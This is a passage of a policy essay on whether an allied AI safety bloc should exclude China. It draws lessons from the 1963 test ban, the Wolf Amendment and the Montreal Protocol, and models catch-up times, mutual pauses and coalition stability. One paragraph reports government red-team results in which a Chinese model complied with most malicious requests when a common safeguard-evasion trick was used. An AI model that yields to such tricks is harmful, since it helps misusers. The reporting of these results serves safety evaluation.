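The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had quarrelled with Mao and had his own reasons to sign. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, suggested in his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of July 1963 that Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible, so that China would stand alone in refusing a treaty that poorer countries cared about. Harriman called this theory too uncertain to guide the talks. Moscow also feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Khrushchev ignored the hints about joint action,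 and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

Beijing accused the other powers of trying to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Chinese notes warned Moscow against any treaty "aimed at depriving the Chinese people of their right to make atomic weapons", according to an Indian foreign ministry analysis held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On 31 July 1963 China instead proposed a conference of heads of government to discuss destroying all nuclear weapons (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). On the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" that served to protect a monopoly (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964).

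The declassified American records largely support Beijing's suspicion. Kennedy did want to stop the Chinese bomb, although he also cared about fallout and about other countries that might build nuclear weapons. Beijing had understood the main point correctly, so reassurance could not have cleared up a misunderstanding.

#### Whether the treaty changed the timetable

China began its nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024). American threats during a crisis over Taiwan that year strongly influenced Mao, who told the Politburo in 1956 that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to supply a model bomb and technical data, but withdrew the offer in a letter in June 1959. Chinese officials code-named their first bomb 596 after that date.

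The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left China by August 1960. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, judge this a significant setback that came far too late to stop the programme. So the withdrawal of Soviet help delayed the programme and also gave China a grievance to commemorate. The chip controls have had a similar mixed effect.

In November 1962 Chinese leaders created a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to speed up China's first nuclear test. By March 1963 the weapons designers had submitted a preliminary theoretical design. Both steps came before the July talks in Moscow that produced the treaty. China tested the bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing.

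Critics of exclusion could argue that China expected a test ban and hurried to build a bomb first, but the evidence for this is mixed. The three powers had been negotiating since 1958, and in 1961 the chief of China's general staff said that his country would not let a test ban "cheat" it of a nuclear arsenal. However, Zhang's history does not connect the 1962 commission with the negotiations, and China's leaders were still flexible about the test date in the final weeks. Zhou offered Mao three options in the *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 21 September: a test that autumn, a test the next spring, or a postponement until China had built new bases and begun producing missiles and warheads. The leaders would probably not have considered waiting if they had been desperate to defy the treaty.

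American forecasts can't settle whether China sped up, because their errors mostly reflect the limits of American intelligence. In December 1960 the CIA thought that China could test a nuclear device during 1963. In July 1963 American agencies put the earliest date at early 1964, and in August 1964 they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They had assumed that China would use plutonium, and were surprised that the bomb contained enriched uranium from a plant they thought was too new to have made enough.

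China tested its first hydrogen bomb in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, a shorter interval than for any of the other four early nuclear powers. A Chinese research group had started on the theory in December 1960, but the treaty may have added urgency, since Marshal Nie Rongzhen called for quick work on hydrogen bombs in September 1963, a month after it. Zhang attributes the later haste to pressure from the top. Mao complained that three more years was too slow, and the responsible ministry wanted to beat every other nuclear power's record. Zhang relies heavily on Chinese memoirs and official histories, which might emphasise national determination over reaction to foreigners.

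The treaty had a clearer effect on China's diplomacy. In conversations published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, a Chinese official asked Pakistan not to sign, or at least to attach conditions, but Pakistan signed. China timed its second test, in May 1965, to fall during a conference of Asian and African countries. According to a Chinese account in the same archive, Mao expected condemnation when he decided to go ahead.

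The attempt to isolate Beijing largely failed. Nicola Leveringhaus of King's College London describes in a note to Zhang's article how many governments in Asia and Africa welcomed the first Chinese bomb as a blow against a white monopoly. Burr found that Secretary of State Dean Rusk was disappointed by how little the world condemned the bomb. The treaty's main penalty for outsiders was bad publicity, and the countries whose opinion mattered most to China did not criticize it. An allied AI pact could face the same problem if developing countries see it as a way to keep technology from them, as Pakistan has already warned.

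France, an American ally, also refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, even though Kennedy was prepared to hint at nuclear assistance if it cooperated. It went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. France was friendly to the United States but, like China, had an unfinished arsenal. Since it behaved much as China did, its case suggests that China's unfinished arsenal mattered more than its hostility.

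#### How China came in

China never signed the 1963 treaty but eventually complied with it. It carried out its first underground test in 1969, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests*, and its last atmospheric test in 1980. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having to give up any weapons, because the treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested before 1967.

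China then helped negotiate the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. It announced a moratorium on its own testing in July 1996 (IAEA, *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission*, 1996) and signed the treaty in September, on the day it opened for signature. China had by then conducted 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States. It already had a force that could deter an attack, so it accepted a rule that left it far behind in test experience.

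The nuclear case qualifies Salib and Goldstein's claim that China would refuse to accept permanent second place. China accepted second place in nuclear weapons once that position was safe. Reaching that point took more than three decades, far longer than anyone proposing an allied AI regime expects to have.

### The Wolf Amendment and the Tiangong space station

The Wolf Amendment, a spending restriction that Congress first passed in April 2011 and has renewed ever since, bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Representative Frank Wolf, for whom it is named, cited espionage and China's human rights record. Unlike the test ban, it sets no common rules, so it is evidence about excluding a country from a partnership, not from a safety regime.

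The United States runs the International Space Station with Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister of science said his country hoped to become a partner, but the United States turned the request down. China launched a small space laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, and the first module of its permanent station, Tiangong, in April 2021.

*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) presents both sides of the argument. Dan Hart, a former space executive, argues that the ban failed to slow China, won no improvement in human rights and strengthened Beijing's resolve to build its own station. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has also published an argument that exclusion pushed China to develop parallel capabilities.

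The dates give this limited support. China's leaders approved their crewed programme, Project 921, in September 1992, six years before the first piece of the International Space Station reached orbit. A space station was the last of the programme's three steps. Hung (2022), in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, points out that Tiangong-1 went up only five months after the amendment passed, too soon for the law to have sped it up much. He concludes that exclusion was at most a minor stimulus.

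The schedule also suggests that exclusion did not produce a crash programme, which should have finished the station early. In September 2010, seven months before the amendment, China's leadership approved a plan to finish the station by about 2020. Engineers finished it in late 2022, after a heavy rocket failed in 2017 and delayed the work.

If China had had astronauts on the International Space Station, it might have built a smaller station of its own, or built one later. Nobody can test this, but Russia was a partner and still announced plans for a separate station, which suggests that partners keep their own ambitions.

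Hung also reports that some Chinese scholars compare the amendment to the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, the American law that barred Chinese labourers from immigrating. He doubts that the comparison explains much about today's space policy, but it indicates how people in the excluded country can see a rule as part of a long history of humiliation, even when its sponsor justified it by concerns about espionage and human rights.

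China's partnerships changed more visibly than its pace. It is developing a lunar research station with Russia and has recruited other countries to join, in competition with the American-led Artemis programme. Beijing did something similar in AI when it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Here too, the American ban was not the only cause, because the two countries would probably have competed for partners anyway.

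Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, defends the amendment in the same debate, stressing how narrow it is. It applies to bilateral contacts by a few bodies, NASA can certify that a contact carries no risk, and other American agencies deal with China freely. The American military, for example, warns Beijing when objects in orbit might hit Chinese spacecraft. A government can therefore refuse partnership and still exchange safety warnings.

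But warnings have limits. In November 2025 Chinese officials delayed the return of three astronauts after something struck their spacecraft. Some people online called for the American company SpaceX to rescue them, but its capsule and the Chinese one use different docking mechanisms, as The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* explains. The crew came home in another Chinese ship. Engineers cannot make equipment compatible during an emergency, and an AI incident channel would be similarly limited if the two sides had never agreed on what to report or how to test a model.

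China is still excluded. The amendment doesn't list steps that would entitle China to full cooperation, and American politics keeps the law in place. Cheng said in a 2025 debate that it has support in both parties and that "nobody wants to be seen as repealing it". Even Hart opposes a unilateral repeal, because he thinks Beijing would see it as a concession. He wants small agreements on rescue and scientific data first.

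### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best case for starting with a small group. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

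China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both used few CFCs per person, but their factories were already making the chemicals, and millions of households were buying their first refrigerators. Chinese officials called the protocol unfair, rather than an attempt at containment, because rich countries had caused the damage and their chemical companies would own the substitutes that poorer countries would have to buy.

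The protocol treated countries outside it, which it calls non-parties, in several ways:

- **A ban on the chemicals.** From 1990 members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties.
- **A ban on products.** Members were due to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from about 1993.
- **An exemption for good behaviour.** A non-party that could show it was following the rules could escape these bans without joining.

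The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The parties later dropped the idea as impractical.

Developing countries that joined could wait ten years before making cuts, but China still stayed out. At a conference in London in March 1989, its delegation argued for an international fund. In June 1990 the members agreed to create one to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals in developing countries. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

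Money seems to have been the main reason China joined. The 1987 text already included the import bans, the exemption and the ten-year delay, but China still refused. It joined within a year of getting the fund it had asked for. The money also mattered later. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, and China stopped producing the chemicals in 2007, more than two years ahead of the deadline.

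The trade penalties were probably still important. China hoped to export refrigerators, and the ban on products containing CFCs was due within two years of its joining. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the penalties held the agreement together, because once most countries had joined, the rest had more to lose by staying out. The threat was so effective that members hardly ever had to apply the penalties.

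The threat of trade penalties alone was enough to make South Korea and Taiwan comply with the Montreal Protocol. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) describes how South Korea had been expanding its CFC production until it realised it could lose access to Western markets. It joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway to protect its exports. Both economies depended heavily on selling manufactured goods to members. China in 1990 depended much less on those sales, and its future demand for CFCs was large enough that it could bargain for money.

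Open membership mattered because the trade threat and the money depended on it. The threat of lost trade gives a country a reason to comply only if complying ends the threat, and money can persuade a country to join only if it is allowed to join. The Wolf Amendment meets neither condition. The 1963 treaty was open to everyone, but it offered China nothing for signing and would have taken away what China most wanted.

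There is little sign that being outside the treaty made China use more CFCs than it otherwise would have. Its consumption rose quickly both before and after it joined, because the rules let it delay its cuts. Even with China a member, emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012. Scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings. They could trace the emissions because instruments in other countries can detect CFCs in the air, but no comparable instrument can detect an AI training run from abroad.

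### What the three cases can teach about AI

Leaving China out did not start the Chinese programme in any of these cases. There is weak evidence that it hardened Chinese resolve in the nuclear and space cases, and no evidence that it slowed China down. But these three cases cannot settle whether an allied AI regime would speed up the race. They all involve China, so they are not independent. Other factors, such as the Sino-Soviet split and the growth of China's economy, also influenced each case, and nobody knows what China would have done if the others had let it in. The comparison is most useful for identifying which features of AI would make the outcome different.

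| Regime | How far China was behind | What going faster could win | Limits on the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 19 years after the first American bomb | A deterrent, which is still useful if it comes late | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water; underground tests allowed |
| Wolf Amendment | 40 years after the first Soviet space station | Prestige and partners | None |
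| Montreal Protocol | Little: CFCs were an old technology | More sales of a chemical that was losing its market | Deep cuts, later a complete phase-out |
| Allied AI regime | Months | Possibly a lasting military and economic lead | Common standards and a slower pace |

China was so far behind in 1963 that even a crash programme could not have overtaken the United States or the Soviet Union, so the members could ignore its speed when setting their own. In AI, the lead is a matter of months, and a modest acceleration could decide who is ahead. A Chinese reaction too small to detect in the history of its nuclear programme could therefore matter a great deal in AI.

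The value of being first also differs. China's bomb served its purpose although four other countries had built one earlier, and Beijing was able to consider postponing its test. No country could gain a decisive advantage by producing CFCs quickly, so members of the Montreal Protocol could cut their own use without much fear of those outside. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, they will have a reason to hurry that was absent in these cases. If they continue to see AI mainly as something to spread through the economy, as the "AI Plus" plan suggests, the ozone case becomes a better guide.

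How far members restrained themselves seems to have affected how the regimes fared. The signatories of the 1963 treaty kept building weapons, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers' arms programmes by making underground testing routine. That gave Beijing good grounds to call it a disguised attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries accepted the earliest and strictest limits, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely. China could argue about who should pay, but it could hardly say that the rules existed only to hold it back.

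The founding members of the Montreal Protocol had an easier choice than AI companies would have. Chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell in place of CFCs, and American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did nothing. A frontier AI company that slows down has no substitute product to sell, and its government may fear losing the lead. The Montreal example therefore supports starting with a group whose members actually limit themselves, but doing so was unusually easy for those members.

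## How long a leading bloc could slow down before being caught

The lead in frontier AI is only a matter of months, so a bloc that slowed down would have to consider how soon China would catch up. The catch-up time is how long China would need to match today's best American models if American developers stopped building better ones. It can be longer than the lead, because a follower learns less from a leader that has stopped producing anything new.

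### Why defenders want the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 through tighter chip controls and less distillation. With that lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the lead to grow by itself, since a company with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its models to build their successors. Washington would also have a stronger bargaining position when asking Beijing to cooperate on safety.

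In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei imagined America two years ahead of China and able to spend perhaps six months of that lead on making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he saw "no options", because China might dominate if America slowed down, and both sides' systems might be unsafe if it didn't. He preferred to gain a lead through export controls, which hold China back, because speeding up uses the time that a lead is supposed to provide. He thought one law could bind all the Western companies, but only compelling evidence of a danger to everyone might persuade Washington and Beijing to agree to limits.

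The safety record of Chinese companies gives defenders another reason. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. American government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A slowdown that put such models in the lead could leave the world less safe. But these figures are a year or more old, and they measure resistance to misuse, not the risk of losing control of a model.

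The most direct reply is ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding lists seven assumptions in the *2028* paper that he considers unfounded, three of which affect the value of a lead. He doubts that the decisive years will be over by 2028, since people have been saying that human-level AI is two years away for as long as he has worked on the subject. He doubts that armies could put new AI capabilities to use within weeks, because electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies and economies. He is also not convinced that a large American lead makes outcomes safer.

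The self-improvement that Amodei reported in September weakens the objection about timing more than the one about slow adoption. Ding had allowed for faster AI research and still expected companies and armies to take a long time to reorganise around AI. If he is right, a year's lead in models matters less than Anthropic supposes, and a bloc could slow down with less risk.

Ding quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding competitors can sometimes lower the safety risk. That finding is about the number of teams, and in the same model a leader that knows it is further ahead takes more precautions, which supports Anthropic. Ding's better argument is that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments later want to verify agreements with features built into the chips. He accepts that the controls might be justified anyway, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge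 the harm to cooperation.

Modest safety rules may not require a large lead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the concrete measures that safety advocates request, short of a pause, would set America back by 1% to 2% of the race, and America has about ten times China's compute. If so, companies could start testing and reporting without waiting. The estimate doesn't cover Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two, which is longer than any measured lead.

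### How far ahead American models are

Nobody can observe the lead directly, because companies use their best models in private before releasing them. Analysts instead compare published test scores, counting how long ago an American model reached a rival model's current score. Many use "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, as a rough guide to China because the best ones are mostly Chinese.

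*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was about 53 days when Moonshot launched the model on 24 October, and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so any single figure depends on the date chosen.

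Others use different yardsticks:

- Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and averages the lag since January 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task a model can complete half the time.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.
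- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considers only hacking.
- In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, a group of AI forecasters gives a judgement instead of a measurement.

| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on a general index | 4 months on average |
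| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Judgement of China's overall position | 4 to 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably fairer. The gap in hacking also looks wider than the gap in general ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average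 of 76.2% for leading American models. Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be longer. But Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have started to keep their best models proprietary, and comparisons of open-weight models miss those, so the lead could also be shorter.

None of the estimates reaches 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's target. Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even if no one slowed down. Trends fitted to a small number of models often break, but these don't suggest that the lead is widening on its own.

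Estimates of how long America could pause before China caught up also vary. In November 2025 governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, quoted an estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

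Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model in which a six-month lead buys a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader begins at 0. The follower is six months behind, at −0.058, and each month it advances by

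own research + *δ* × gap.

The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and *δ* (delta) is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. With a gap of 0.058 and a *δ* of 0.106, diffusion adds about 0.0062 to the follower's capability in the first month. The follower's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion accounts for about 81% of its progress that month.

In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower's own research therefore doubles in speed every year, and speeds up slightly more as better AI models help with the work.

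If the leader keeps going, the follower reaches the leader's starting point in six months. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and diffusion shrinks with it. Stepping the equation forward month by month gives these figures:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research | Diffusion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 | 81% |
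| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0% |

The follower draws level after 12 months, by which time it is advancing at less than half its original speed.

A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current level, even with no diffusion. It would be faster because the leader had less compute during those six months than it has now.

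Gan also gives a simpler formula for a follower whose own research doesn't speed up. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

With no diffusion, the ratio of pause length to lead is 1, so a six-month lead allows a six-month pause, the figure MIRI's researchers quoted. When diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the ratio is about 2. On that assumption, America could stop for about six months if its lead is three months, and for 16 to 20 months if its lead is eight to ten.

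The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, not a result. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion's share under the simpler formula is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan describes the inputs as scenario assumptions, not estimates of what either country can do.

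The assumed follower also looks weak compared with what is known about China's compute. Its own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would be. China probably has at least 9% of America's compute now, because the 11-fold American advantage that Anthropic cites assumes that Washington has closed the gaps in its controls. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do research at about 0.3 times the leader's speed. In Gan's results, a follower near that level catches up in about nine months.

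Restricting the follower's access to technology lengthens the catch-up time less than supporters might hope. Gan represents hardware restrictions by halving the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, which raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate of diffusion, which better protection against theft and distillation might achieve, raises it to 14.9 months.

Critics of exclusion fear that China would respond by speeding up its research, which would let it catch up sooner. By the same equation, China would catch up in eight to nine months if it doubled its research speed. But doubling that speed takes four times the compute, and the chip controls have left China with less compute.

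### When a slowdown raises the risk

Gan also calculates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe while both countries develop it. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with a 75% chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe. Those numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are not forecasts. The follower races throughout and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast.

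The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends as soon as one country reaches 1, perhaps because it uses its AI to neutralise the other's. In the last column, the follower keeps going until it also reaches 1.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
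| Stops for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps the monthly risk of catastrophe | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

The last two rules cut the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when models are most dangerous, and a less careful follower then catches up. This leaves the world at greater risk than in an open race. Fixed limits on research compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

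This conflicts with the advice of the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk cap to fixed compute shares because a cap saves most of the delay for the late stages. However, the group proposes relaxing the cap if China accelerates, and Gan's simulated cap doesn't adjust in this way.

The defenders' plan depends heavily on the danger ending when the leader wins the race. If the follower carries on, a 12-month stop by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. In Gan's simulation, the same stop lowers the risk to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety findings. A bloc that kept those findings from China would therefore lose most of the benefit of its slowdown.

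### A mutual pause with a time limit

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, so the pause can last longer than 12 months. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the risk to 7% if the danger ends with the first arrival, but only to 79% if the follower later carries on.

A mutual pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. Both countries' compute keeps growing while their capabilities stand still, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster, leaving the leader less time to discover the breach and restart. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

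Gan uses a simple game to find out when this makes an agreement impossible. Each country values a pause at 2.5 if both keep it, an open race at 1.0 and its own successful secret breakout at 3.2. If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets only 1.0. Monitors therefore need to catch about 32% of breakouts in time. At that rate, the average payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the pause.

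As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to find breaches more quickly to keep up that 32%, and faster monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the monitoring cost that Gan assumes, this limit is reached when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Changing the assumptions moves the date:

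- If monitoring costs half as much, a pause is supportable for 31.8 months.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the limit is 25.5 months.
- If the leader needs two months to restart after a warning, the limit falls to 10.9 months.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, or if the follower has the leader's compute, the pause never becomes worthwhile. With cheaper monitoring, even a follower with equal compute could start one.

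None of these dates is a prediction. No evidence supports the values that Gan gives to winning or surviving, and the risks in the game are milder than those in the simulation. With the simulated risks, a pause works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. The game also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that broke out at the start of a 36-month pause would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach 1 first after restarting.

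By the same arithmetic, a bloc that begins without China has an earlier deadline. If the allies stopped alone while China raced, then after five months China would be about 6.9 months from catching up. At that point, in Gan's example, a mutual pause would only just justify the cost of its inspectors. If the allies waited longer, China might agree to join a pause that was no longer worth that cost.

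### Whether China's pace follows America's

Some people think the bloc could slow the whole race without China's agreement. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It also says American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, so racing ahead might let China steal their best systems almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead. *America First*, a newsletter essay from summer 2026, raises the possibility that a slowdown in America alone could slow progress worldwide, without a treaty.

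In Gan's equation, if the leader stops, the follower takes twice as long to make the same progress, but its own research keeps growing and it eventually catches the leader. The leader can stay ahead until it reaches 1, after 47 months, by devoting only about 0.85% of its compute to capability research instead of its usual 50%. By then the follower has caught up, so the leader has no time left to respond to a surprise. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

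*America First* also suggests that companies could hold back public releases while continuing to improve their internal models. That would reduce diffusion and help protect the lead, but it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei, since companies use their internal models to build the next ones.

Much of the evidence that China depends on American work comes from American companies, which want protection from distillation. Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" for Chinese labs, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. *America First* relies mostly on social media posts and admits that its argument is speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each non-American release derives from public American models, which would help.

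Moonshot's record is the best evidence that a follower can do more than copy the leader. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by scaling up its data, algorithms and architecture with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. K3 also took first place on a public ranking of models that write web interfaces. Copying alone cannot put a follower ahead, so Moonshot must have added something of its own, at least in that narrow skill.

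American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn, creating a rough natural experiment. For about two months Chinese companies released no new flagship models, and many commentators concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Then Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls the clearest counterexample to that view. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. That counts against the strongest claims of dependence, but Moonshot might have collected American outputs before the defences improved, quick copying would also produce a short lag, and distillation is only one form of diffusion.

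A better test would be how much of the gap China closes when American progress stops. In Gan's calibration, the follower closes about 60% of the gap in the first six months of a halt. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would close all of it in that time. If Chinese companies caught up within six months, that would refute the claim that four fifths of their progress comes from diffusion. So would Chinese models regularly passing private tests before any American model did.

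A shorter halt would reveal little about how much China depends on the allies. After three months, the dependent follower would have closed about 34% of the gap and the independent one about 44%, a difference that benchmarks could easily miss. The allies would need nearly the full six months to find out, but in Gan's example a mutual pause stops being viable after about five.

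## Whether the members would keep to their own restraint

Gan treats the leading side as one actor that can decide to slow down. A real bloc would contain several companies competing for customers, staff and investors, and several governments answering to different voters. Even if denial gave the bloc a lead of a year or two, its members would have to choose to spend that time on safety rather than on getting ahead of one another.

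### When a coalition holds

Economists studying cartels first worked out when members would keep to a shared restraint. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues studied companies that agree to keep prices high while others stay outside. They called such a group stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Countries that do nothing to keep the air clean still benefit from it, just as companies outside a cartel benefit from its high prices.

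To illustrate the test with an invented example, suppose the bloc has five frontier developers. Each developer that holds back makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 0.3 to each of the five, but it loses 1 in revenue and position. If *k* developers hold back, each of them gets 0.3 × *k* − 1, and each developer that keeps racing gets 0.3 × *k*.

| Developers holding back | Each one's payoff if restraint costs 1 | Payoff of a developer that races | Each one's payoff if restraint costs 1.6 |
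|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Each developer that holds back loses 1 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. Three developers holding back would each lose 0.1 overall, so they would give up. Four would each gain 0.2, and none would leave, because the other three would then give up and the one that left would get 0. A fifth developer would get 1.2 by racing while the four hold back and only 0.5 by joining them, so it stays out. The smallest self-enforcing group is therefore four, the first whole number above the loss divided by the benefit (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3).

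Now suppose China races outside the bloc. A developer that slows down loses customers to Chinese companies as well as to its neighbours, and the cost of restraint rises to 1.6. At least six members would then have to hold back for each to benefit (1.6 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 5.3), but the bloc has only five. Even if all five held back, each would lose 0.1.

The group can hold together even if an outsider races. With five developers, restraint is worthwhile as long as it costs each of them less than 1.5, so the group would survive a milder Chinese challenge. It could also survive a cost of 1.6 if accidents convinced the developers that each one's restraint was worth 0.45 to the others, because four members would again be enough.

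Barrett concluded from similar calculations that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when they gain little from cooperating. Penalties can change that. At the original cost, all five developers would hold back if the penalty for leaving the group were more than 0.7, the difference between 1.2 and 0.5. Trade penalties deterred countries from leaving the Montreal Protocol. The American government could impose penalties on AI developers by law.

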